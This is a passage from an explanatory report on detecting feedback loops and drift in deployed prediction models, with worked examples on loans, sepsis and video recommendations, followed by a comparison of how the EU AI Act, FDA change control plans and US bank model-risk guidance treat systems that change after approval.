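Suppose two income bins each held 50% of applicants when the bank approved its model. The lower bin now holds 60% and the upper one 40%. The lower bin contributes 0.1 × ln(1.2), or 0.018, and the upper bin contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, so the PSI is about 0.04.

Under a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means substantial change. If the baseline data is split evenly between two bins, the new split has to reach about 66/34 to pass the lower threshold and 74/26 to pass the upper one. These thresholds don't depend on the number of applicants, though a 60/40 split could easily be chance among 50 people but not among 50,000. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two data sets.

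The PSI does not show why the applicants changed. It is 0.04 whether a large local employer closed or the bank's own interest rates drove better-off applicants to a rival. Fybish and Susnjak call a change exogenous if it comes from outside the model, as when a population ages, and endogenous if the model's deployment causes it.

Some feedback loops leave the index at zero. In the earlier example of a self-fulfilling interest rate, the bank's higher rate raised defaults from 80 to 120 per 1,000 borrowers. The borrowers' incomes when they applied were the same as before, so comparing inputs would not reveal the loop. Comparing predictions with outcomes wouldn't reveal it either, because the model had predicted 120.

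Outcomes also arrive late. A bank waits three years for the full result of a three-year loan, and if it refits its model every month, it will have replaced the model 36 times by then. It never gets a result for applicants it refused. Banks therefore rely heavily on checks of inputs and scores, which are available at once.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that current tools mainly raise alerts about data quality that do not show whether a problem affects the model. It proposes tests that reproduce a change on reference data, and it distinguishes changes in the population from changes in how software prepares the data. Such a test could reveal that a new version of the application form had corrupted the income field, but not whether the bank's earlier decisions had changed who applies.

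### Adding noise to the predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a search engine with a model that predicts whether a result is "newsy". The model has learned that newsy results get more clicks. If the search engine features results with high scores, they get more clicks, which raises their scores further. Today's and tomorrow's scores would be strongly correlated even without this loop, so the correlation doesn't show that the loop exists. Switching the model off for a while would help the operator find out, but other software may depend on the model.

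An operator can detect feedback by adding a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. Because the number is random, it is unrelated to a result's quality, the season or anything else. If it affects the next round's predictions, it must have done so through feedback.

The video platform from the earlier example, which predicts watch time, can measure its feedback strength by randomly raising half of its predictions by one minute and lowering the other half by one minute. Suppose that in the next round, the model predicts an average of 12.5 minutes for videos with raised predictions and 11.5 for those with lowered predictions. The two-minute gap has produced a one-minute gap, so the feedback strength is 1/2 = 0.5. A holiday that made everyone watch more would raise both averages and leave the gap unchanged.

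With noise of varying size, the estimate is the slope of a regression line:

*b* = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

Its standard error is the standard deviation of the next predictions, divided by the standard deviation of the noise and by the square root of the number of cases. Suppose the next predictions have a standard deviation of 5 minutes across videos and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 minute. With 10,000 videos, the standard error is 5/(1 × 100) = 0.05. The platform can reduce it by adjusting for each video's current prediction. If that leaves a standard deviation of only 1 minute in the next predictions, the standard error falls to 0.01. An operator who halves the noise needs four times as many cases for the same precision.

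Operators can use the method without guessing how the loop works, which is useful where many models feed into one another. Wager and colleagues also extend it to nonlinear feedback, including feedback that jumps at a threshold.

The pilot study used a search engine's live model, but the feedback was simulated. The researchers took about 100,000 records from old logs, used half to fit the model, and added feedback to the other half with about six rules, which raised a feature of some cases after a high prediction. Over five simulated periods, they added noise to the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. A change of one standard deviation moves a 50% prediction by about 2.5 percentage points. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump, even though the rules broke one of its assumptions. However, the researchers had specified where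 to look for the jump. The study shows that small amounts of noise can be enough to detect feedback, but it does not establish whether the search engine had a feedback loop.

Adding noise makes every prediction slightly worse, so it is worthwhile only when the feedback is strong enough. Ignoring feedback of strength *b* adds a squared error of *b*² times the average squared prediction, whereas correcting it adds mainly the variance of the noise. If the platform's predictions average 10 minutes, with the same spread as before, ignoring a feedback strength of 0.5 adds about 31 to the squared error, and correcting it adds about 1. At a strength of 0.05, ignoring the feedback adds only 0.3, so permanent noise would add more error than the loop does.

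The basic estimate also assumes that one video's prediction doesn't affect how much people watch another. On a real page, moving one video up pushes others down. The gap between the two groups would then include viewing time that the raised videos took from the lowered ones, so the platform could overestimate how much total viewing depends on its predictions.

### Reading the feedback from two updates

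Hardt shows that, under ideal conditions, an operator can find the feedback strength from three successive versions of the model, without adding noise. In the earlier table, the predictions for one video were 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes. The first update changed the prediction by 5 minutes and the second by 2.5, so the feedback strength is 2.5/5 = 0.5. If the platform uses a penalty *d* on large predictions, it must multiply this ratio by 1 + *d* to get the feedback strength.

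From the same numbers, the platform can calculate the stable signal, the part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the model, as 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes. Retraining would then settle at a prediction of 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes, which the platform can deploy immediately.

The calculation fails if the world changes between updates. Suppose the video becomes more popular for unrelated reasons, and its stable signal rises from 10 to 12 minutes before the second update. The third prediction is then 12 + 0.5 × 15 = 19.5. The ratio becomes 4.5/5 = 0.9, and the formula gives a stable point of 60 minutes instead of the correct 24.

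The method can find feedback where there is none. If a platform's predictions had no influence and viewing grew from 10 minutes to 15 and then 17.5 for other reasons, the three versions of the model would match those in the original example. Hardt acknowledges that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback strength without further assumptions. Random noise avoids this problem because it creates two groups that experience the same outside changes. It also works on a model that has stopped changing, for which Hardt's ratio would be zero divided by zero.

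### Switching labels in a stream of cases

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a detector for data streams, where cases arrive one after another. Performative drift is concept drift caused by a model's own predictions.

The detector temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, a bank might label every applicant in the lower half of the income range "will repay" and those in the upper half "will default", then swap the labels after every 1,000 applicants. If approvals attract similar applicants, the mix of applicants should change with each swap. Changes caused by an outside trend would usually not follow that schedule.

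The detector compares the first 100 cases in each period with the last 100. It then tests whether the mix changed differently for correctly and incorrectly labeled cases. The main experiments used 50 simulated streams of 100,000 cases for each setting. In most of these experiments, a correct label made similar cases more common.

Detection was reliable when the feedback was strong and the periods were long enough for it to build up. In streams without performative drift, the detector raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as low, but it is high for a test with a 1% significance level. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they happened more often than the swaps. A slow trend could mislead the detector if it moved a cluster of cases from one half of the pattern to the other within a single period.

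They also tried two standard drift detectors alongside a simple model that labels a case by whether its value is above zero. ADWIN, which detects changes in the data, found all but the weakest drift and did better than the checkerboard, but it cannot distinguish performative drift from any other kind. DDM, which detects rising prediction errors, missed the drift every time because the feedback was making the cases easier to predict, so errors were not rising.

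A company would want its ordinary model to keep handling most cases during the test. When the simple model handled a quarter of them, the checkerboard's detection rate fell from 100% to 58%, and when it handled half, to 4%. The model quickly pushed the data into a stable state, leaving no further drift to detect. An operator who waits until a system has settled may therefore conclude that it never had a feedback loop.

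Because no data set with confirmed performative drift was available, the last experiments added artificial feedback to three real data sets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan applications, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. The most serious limitation is that the operator must deliberately give wrong answers. A bank that followed the pattern would refuse half of its applicants because of their income and then, 1,000 applicants later, refuse the other half.

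### Testing before deployment

In a follow-up, *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose testing for feedback while an organisation is still collecting its training data. The organisation randomly assigns each person one of two predictions, treats them accordingly and compares the two groups' outcomes. The assignment must be random because, if an existing model or an expert chose the predictions, people with high-risk labels would default more often even without feedback, since the labels had sorted them by risk.

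If the outcome occurs with probability *α*₀ after one prediction and *α*₁ after the other, their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*α*₀ + *α*₁) − (*α*₀ + *α*₁)²] / [2(*α*₀ − *α*₁)²]

where 3.84 is the critical value of a chi-squared test at the 5% level. This is the size at which the expected difference only just counts as significant. Chance would put about half of real tests below that line, so a bank that wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs roughly twice as many people. The table applies this to borrowers who default 8% of the time at the ordinary interest rate.

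| Default rate after a "high risk" label and a higher interest rate | Borrowers per group, by the formula | Borrowers per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 430 | 880 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 9% | 6,000 | 12,200 |
| 8.5% | 23,300 | 47,500 |

In the first row, the bank would charge 880 randomly chosen people a higher rate, and about 35 of them would default because of the test.

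Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects that are too small to detect in the available sample "regions of indistinguishability". They found one in data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated position as the prediction and clicks as the outcome, and found an effect in the full data for men's clothes but not for women's. The effect was so small that they detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 men's records and 9% of samples of 10,000.

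A negative result is also less conclusive than a positive one. If a "high risk" label made some borrowers default and prompted others to budget more carefully, the two effects could cancel out in the totals. Even a positive result shows only that predictions affect outcomes, while a feedback loop also requires those outcomes to affect later predictions. Late outcomes delay the test just as they delay ordinary monitoring.

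Since an operator can't run experiments on everything, simulation can help it decide what to watch. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems*, a summary of the research behind FairSense, describes simulating many possible futures for a system before deployment. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the few design choices or outside conditions that most affect the results. The operator can monitor those closely, although the simulation may leave out a loop that its designers didn't think of.

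### How large should a holdout group be?

A holdout group supplies data that the model hasn't influenced. In a hospital, doctors don't receive risk scores for patients in this group but can offer them all the usual treatments. The hospital trains each new version of the model only on these patients. In the sepsis example, 60% of high-risk patients in the holdout group would still develop very low blood pressure, so the new model would correctly predict 60% even though early treatment had halved the rate among other high-risk patients.

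If the hospital chooses the holdout group at random, the group also works as a control group. The hospital can compare the group's outcomes with those of other patients to find out whether the model helps, which changes in AUC don't reliably show.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large the group should be. If it is too small, the next model will be inaccurate for everyone who relies on it. If it is too large, many patients go without a useful score. Suppose that going without one costs each patient an average harm of *d*, and that a model trained on *n* patients causes an average harm of *a*/*n* to each of the others through its errors. For *N* patients in total, the harm is

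*d n* + (*a*/*n*)(*N* − *n*)

This is smallest when *n* = √(*aN*/*d*), so the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. If *d* is 0.003 extra bad outcomes per patient and *a* is 0.75, a health service with 400,000 patients should hold out 10,000 of them, or 2.5%. One with 1.6 million patients should hold out 20,000, or 1.25%. But a hospital with 4,000 patients would have to hold out 1,000, or 25%. Holdout groups therefore suit national health services much better than single hospitals.

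Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score that doctors use to decide who should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. For a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a model refitted every five years, they estimated an optimal holdout group of 10,271 of the 400,000 pregnancies, with a plausible range of about 8,100 to 12,400. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases over five years was almost the same (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size matters little. They recommend choosing a larger group when in doubt, because the harm can rise steeply when the group is too small.

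Their figures imply that the women in the holdout group would have roughly 15 to 30 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if their doctors had seen the scores. This is a rough estimate, partly because the researchers didn't have the original patient data and used a synthetic substitute to estimate how accuracy improves with more training data.

They also compared holdout groups with never updating the model and with naively retraining it on everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from either alternative eventually grows at least in proportion to the number of patients. With a holdout group of the right size and sufficiently frequent updates, the harm grows more slowly, and eight times as many patients means about four times the harm. Among other things, they assumed that true risk keeps changing and that a more accurate score helps more. If risk stays the same, there is little reason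 to update the model.

A hospital can't replace the holdout group with patients who had a score but received no treatment, because untreated patients differ from treated ones. The model can also influence care in the holdout group if doctors learn which patients it tends to flag and start treating similar patients in that group. Assigning different doctors to the two groups would prevent this.

### Is it fair to withhold a useful prediction?

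Patients in a holdout group give up the benefit of a risk score so that later patients can have a better model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* describes this as a conflict between a doctor's duty to the individual and the welfare of the population. A doctor should normally use a good score when one is available. But if every doctor does so and the hospital retrains the model on the results, the scores eventually become worse for everyone.

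There are three main ways to choose the group, and each has an ethical or statistical drawback:

| How the hospital chooses | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Individual patients at random | The group represents all patients | Patients haven't agreed to go without a score |
| Whole hospitals or areas at random | Patients in one place get the same care | Care depends on where someone lives, and the chosen places may be unusual |
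| Volunteers | Patients have a choice | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the new model may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer |

British hospitals don't necessarily need patients' consent to train a model on their records or to use a model in their care. However, withholding a score can put a patient at a disadvantage, so *Ethical considerations* suggests that consent may be ethically necessary even where the law doesn't require it. But asking for consent would probably bias the sample. Where missing a warning could cause serious harm, a holdout group may be unacceptable even if patients volunteer.

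Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to use a holdout group, because without one the whole population gets a worse score. They accept that this doesn't apply where leaving even one patient without a score would be intolerable, and they consider holdout groups more acceptable for conditions such as tooth decay, where each patient has little to lose. James Liley and Louis Aslett co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent endorsements.

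A hospital can justify a holdout group more easily from the first day than years later, when the model already needs retraining. When the hospital first introduces the model, nobody knows whether it improves care there, so withholding it from a random group is much like running an ordinary trial. After the trial has shown a benefit, the hospital knows that it is withholding something useful.

### Exploration and weighting

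To learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, the bank has to use random exploration, which means lending to a random selection of the people it would normally refuse. A holdout group isn't enough, because loan officers who decide without the model will still refuse some applicants.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants score above the bank's cutoff and 400 score below it. The bank lends to all 600, and 30 default. It also lends to a random tenth of the others, and 12 of those 40 default. In the combined records, 42 of 640 borrowers defaulted, or 6.6%. This badly underestimates the risk across all applicants, because most of the low scorers are missing from the records.

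The bank can correct this by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of being observed. Borrowers above the cutoff were certain to get a loan, so each counts once. Borrowers below it had a one-in-ten chance, so each counts ten times. The estimate becomes 30 + 12 × 10 = 150 defaults per 1,000 applicants, or 15%. The correction for police patrols is similar.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few people represent many. One more default among the 40 would raise the estimated default rate for all applicants by one percentage point. If the bank had lent to only 1% of the low scorers, it would have four such loans, each with a weight of 100, and one more default would raise the estimate by ten points. If it had lent to none of them, it would have no repayment data on low scorers to weight.

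The harm from exploration depends on the decision. A film service loses little by occasionally showing someone an unpopular documentary. If each default costs the bank $3,000, its 12 extra defaults cost $36,000, less the interest from the 28 borrowers who repaid. The 12 people who defaulted may also be left with debts and a damaged credit record. The bank could limit the harm by making smaller loans or exploring only among applicants just below the cutoff, but it would then learn less about larger loans and applicants with lower scores.

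Weighting corrects for which cases the bank observes, but not for how the bank's decisions change the outcomes of those cases. If the bank charges low scorers a higher interest rate and some default because of it, giving those defaults ten times the weight also multiplies the effect of the rate in the weighted data.

### Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

A model can predict what would happen under a particular treatment, instead of what will happen. For the sepsis patients, it would predict a 60% risk of very low blood pressure without early treatment and a 30% risk with it. Both risks stay the same however many patients the doctors treat, so the model no longer looks wrong when a warning leads to treatment that works. The predictions are also more useful to doctors, because they show how much the treatment is likely to help.

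To learn these figures from ordinary records, the hospital has to know who received the treatment and why. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 look seriously ill and have an 80% risk of very low blood pressure without treatment. The other 50 look well and have a 40% risk. Treatment halves either risk. If doctors treat only the patients who look ill, 20 patients in each group develop very low blood pressure. The records then suggest that treatment makes no difference. They also suggest that the risk without treatment is 40%, when the average across all 100 patients is 60%. A model trained on these records would recommend against a treatment that works.

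The usual remedy is to record more, including the patient's appearance. *Ethical considerations* says that measuring interventions directly is often impractical, particularly in the British health service, which lacks the digital systems for it. Even with good records, it is hard to tell how far a score influenced a surgeon's decision to operate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that causal models need either this extra detail or simplifying assumptions, such as a constant underlying risk.

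A hospital could also fix the treatment for each score in advance. It would then know exactly how the model affects care, but doctors could no longer use their own judgement. Varying treatment randomly is the most reliable way to learn the treatment's effect, though it raises the same ethical problems as a holdout group.

### Keeping a frozen copy

The easiest safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the approved model and run it on the same cases as the current one. The operator acts only on the current model's scores, so no one goes without a useful prediction.

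Suppose the bank's average score was 0.88 when it approved the model and is now 0.82. The frozen model gives this year's applicants an average of 0.85. About half of the drop therefore comes from a change in the applicants, and the other half from retraining. The bank can examine the applications on which the two models disagree most.

The comparison doesn't show which model is right. The frozen model may be out of date, as EuroSCORE was when heart surgery became safer. Feedback may also affect the frozen model's scores, because the live model may have influenced who applies and what their credit records contain. A change that affects both models' scores could come from a recession or from the bank's refusals, and the bank would need a holdout group or an experiment to determine which caused it.

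For an agent that learns through memory and tools, the operator would have to preserve the files as well as the model. The operator could then give the current agent and the frozen copy the same refund claims and compare their decisions. A difference that persisted over many claims would show that what the agent had saved was changing its behaviour, even if both copies used the same model. The frozen copy would have to run in a test environment, where it couldn't pay the refunds a second time.

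## What do present rules require when a deployed system changes?

Suppose an operator finds that its current model's outputs differ from those of a frozen copy of the approved model in many cases. Whether the current model still counts as the approved system depends on the country and on what the system does.

The European Union's AI Act contains a general test for changed systems, but it won't apply to lending until December 2027. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. American bank regulators only give advice, which they rewrote in April 2026.

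### The EU's test for a changed system

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not ones that recommend films. Before putting a high-risk system on the market or into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A bank that builds its own loan model is the provider, and it does this check itself.

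If the system later undergoes a "substantial modification", Article 43(4) requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning for the change in the first one, or by showing that the system still complies and has the same purpose.

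Article 43(4) adds a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant.

It is unclear how precise this description has to be. One bank might write that it will refit its model every month on the latest repayments. Another might add that, on a fixed file of 1,000 old applications, the model will always accept between 650 and 750. If a refit lowers the number to 600, the first bank can say that it planned the refit, while the second has clearly gone outside its plan. The Act's wording favours the second bank's approach, because it refers to planned changes in performance as well as in the system, but it doesn't explicitly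 require numerical limits.

The phrase "continue to learn" is also open to dispute. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, describes such systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A program that refits itself every month seems to match this description. If employees refit the model by hand and release each version, the bank could argue that the system doesn't learn and that people replace it. The distinction would make little difference to the test for substantial modification, which already excludes planned changes, but it matters more for the Act's rule on feedback loops.

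### Feedback loops, logs and monitoring

Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. The article describes these loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain.

Few laws address the problem this directly, but the rule doesn't cover loops in systems that have stopped learning. BEACON, the hospital model whose alarms may influence the laboratory tests it relies on, could have such a loop without any retraining. The same paragraph does require all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems, so a provider might still have to deal with the problem under that general duty.

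The Act doesn't specify how to look for a feedback loop or how strong one may be. A bank could test for one with random noise or a holdout group, or it could instead describe the risk in a few paragraphs and claim to have reduced it as far as possible.

Articles 12 and 72 deal with the evidence that providers need. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to check that the system still meets the requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. This could help uncover hidden loops between two systems, but it doesn't give one bank access to another's records.

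A recital to the AI Act, reproduced in the online AI Act Explorer, describes post-market monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn, but excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement. A company that sells crime forecasts may therefore be unable to get the records of where officers went and what they found, which it would need to detect a runaway feedback loop.

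### Later dates and missing guidelines

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the European Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards and guidance were ready, but the lawmakers chose fixed dates.

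Many systems already in use may stay outside the requirements for longer. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system in use before the requirements start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under another recital, a significant change is essentially the same as a substantial modification, so the unclear test also determines whether the high-risk rules ever apply to a bank's existing model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

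AI Act Explorer's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines clarifying the test for substantial modification, and CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was still developing them. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) describes separate draft guidelines, which the Commission published on 19 May, on which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A bank therefore probably couldn't escape the rules by dividing a lending decision among several agents.

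### Change plans for medical devices

An American manufacturer normally needs to make a new FDA submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or before making a major change to its intended use. For software that improves with new data, this could mean frequent submissions.

Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes as part of a device's marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers all AI software in devices, whereas the draft was limited to machine learning. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, calls this the most noteworthy difference from the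 draft.

A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

The first part lists specific changes, such as retraining a model to raise fewer false alarms or adapting it to images from another make of scanner. The second describes where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, and how it will release the update. It also sets the results a new version must achieve. If a version falls short, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The third part compares the modified device with the original and considers the combined effect of all the changes, so a manufacturer can't assess each small change in isolation.

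Some changes fall outside any plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still requires a new submission. If the FDA has authorised a plan for retraining a sepsis model for adults, for example, the manufacturer can't use that plan to start selling the model for newborns, however well the model performs on them. Changes to the plan itself usually need FDA review too.

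The 2022 law that created change plans also stops drift from passing from one product to the next. Many new devices reach the American market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. The law requires manufacturers to use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. Otherwise, each product in a series could stay close to the previous one while the series moved far from anything the FDA had reviewed.

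The FDA has done less about monitoring devices in use. Manufacturers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow loss of accuracy may never lead to such a report. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including detecting changes over time, but the request created no new duties.

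### Advice for American banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, which American regulators had used since 2011 to advise banks on model risk. The two other main federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

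Banks should normally validate a model before its first use, meaning that people with enough expertise and independence check its design, data and limitations. After that, the guidance recommends outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened, and ongoing monitoring to see whether the model still works as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If performance deviates too far from thresholds the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

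The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following it, but they may still act if poor management of its models leads the bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

Some differences from the earlier guidance affect how banks monitor drift. The OCC (2011) told banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new text lets the frequency vary with the model and its use. The old text also discussed "adverse consequences (including financial loss)", whereas the new one defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The risks it describes are the bank's, such as losses and errors in its financial statements, although an applicant wrongly refused a loan also suffers financially. A bank could therefore follow the guidance without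 asking whether its model had become too strict.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a bank refits its loan model on the first day of every month, using a program that never changes. The approved version accepts 700 of a fixed set of 1,000 applications. Each refit makes the model refuse five more, so after two years it accepts only 580. The self-fulfilling interest rate described earlier is part of the cause, so the predictions match the recorded defaults throughout.

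Under the EU rules, an unplanned change is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The eleventh refit lowers the number of applications accepted from the file to 645, which is an unplanned change if the documentation specifies that the model will always accept between 650 and 750. The bank could argue that the refit meets neither condition, because its predictions are still accurate and its purpose is the same. The best answer is that the model must also comply with Article 15(4), so if the bank has let a feedback loop grow that it could have reduced, the change has affected compliance even though the predictions are accurate.

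Someone would still have to find the feedback loop. The Act generally requires providers and users to keep logs for at least six months. If the bank kept them for only that long, an inspector could compare the current model only with a version that had already drifted for 18 months, and would find 30 changed decisions instead of 120. To find all 120, the inspector would need the original model or its results on the old file.

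The FDA doesn't regulate loans, but a manufacturer might retrain a sepsis model every month in the same way. A change plan with fixed performance limits can stop a model that gets worse in small steps, since the total decline eventually crosses a limit, but this depends on the test data. In the earlier example, the model predicts a 60% risk of very low blood pressure, and early treatment reduces the rate to 30%. Suppose the plan allows a new version if its predictions are within five percentage points of the latest observed rates. A refitted version that predicts 30% would pass, while the original would fail because its prediction is off by 30 points. The manufacturer would follow its plan and release a model that underestimates the danger of leaving these patients untreated. A test on records from before deployment, or from a holdout group, would reject the new version.

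An American bank that followed the April guidance might not notice the drift in its loan model. Outcomes analysis would show accurate predictions, and the bank would have no outcomes for the applicants it refused. The bank's reviewers could find the drift by running the current model on the old file, but the guidance doesn't specifically recommend this.

| | EU AI Act | FDA change plan | US bank guidance |
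|---|---|---|---|
| What to compare a new version with | The first assessment and its documentation | The original device and the limits in the plan | Thresholds chosen by the bank |
| Who judges a change first | The provider | The manufacturer, using tests that the FDA has reviewed | The bank |
| Legal force | Binding, for lenders from December 2027 | The authorised plan limits what the manufacturer may change without a new submission | Advice only |
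| When many small changes become visible | If the documentation limits the total change | If the limits are fixed and the test data are free of the model's influence | If the bank keeps an old version or its results |

### An unchanged model in a changed setting

The legal tests in the first two columns are triggered by a change to the system or device, so they work poorly when the model stays the same but people use it differently. For example, Vanderbilt's suicide risk model produced far more false alarms once the hospital began using it on a much broader group of patients, an increase that required no change to the model.

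If a manufacturer had sold that model with an FDA change plan, the hospital's decision would not have counted as a modification by the manufacturer, and the plan would not have required a new test. The manufacturer would need a new submission to market the model for the broader group, but a hospital can widen a device's use without the manufacturer's involvement.

The AI Act partly addresses this. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the conditions of use. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions and monitor how the system works. So if a lender's instructions say that loan officers must read borderline applications, and the officers instead reject every low score unread, the lender is breaking the rules on use. But on a literal reading, there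 is no substantial modification, because neither the system nor its documented purpose has changed, and the provider doesn't have to assess the system again.

The American bank guidance addresses this most directly of the three, though it has the least legal force. It warns that even a sound model can be very risky if a bank misuses it, and that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty. Before a bank extends a model to a new use, the guidance suggests that it consider further analysis and review its controls. This advice fits the earlier example of a pricing team that starts setting interest rates with scores meant for screening applications, but it helps only if the people responsible for the model know about the new use.

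None of the three approaches deals well with a change that happens across many organisations, as when most lenders in a town license the same loan model. Under the bank guidance, banks should consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, but only among their own models, so each lender could validate its copy of the loan model and find nothing wrong.

A bank can give an AI agent more powers without altering its model, which is another way a system's setting can change. The April guidance excludes agents and generative AI, which it describes as new and rapidly evolving. Examiners had nevertheless begun asking banks about them by June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The report's unnamed sources said a central concern was whether AI systems were doing or accessing more than they were meant to.

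On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess such systems. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that one-off validation may be insufficient when updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications change how a system behaves. Steptoe adds that an agent's risk can change considerably when it gains access to customer information or the power to transact, even if its model stays the same. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists "flagging change and scope drift" among the subjects examiners may consider.

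This is close to what an examiner would need to ask about a model that has gradually taken on new jobs. But the framework creates no new requirements, and Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that the framework isn't aimed at traditional models, which earlier guidance already covers. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) An examiner could therefore use the framework to question a bank about a customer service agent whose powers have grown, but the monthly loan model would still fall under the April guidance.

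## What would oversight need in order to track the drift?

An examiner who suspects that a bank's loan model has drifted needs something to compare it with, but current rules largely let the bank decide what to keep. Established practice offers little help. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms for monitoring AI systems in use were still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

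NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants, including developers, companies that use AI and independent evaluators. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from 87 papers into themes. This method shows which problems practitioners raise, but not how common or serious they are. The work focuses on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider it relevant to other kinds.

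The table applies their six categories of monitoring to a bank's loan model.

| Category | General question | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do predictions match repayments? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Do scores arrive on time? |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Do loan officers understand the scores and still read borderline applications? |
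| Security | Can the system resist attacks and misuse? | Could an outsider tamper with the data? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Does the bank keep the logs that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Who can no longer get credit? |

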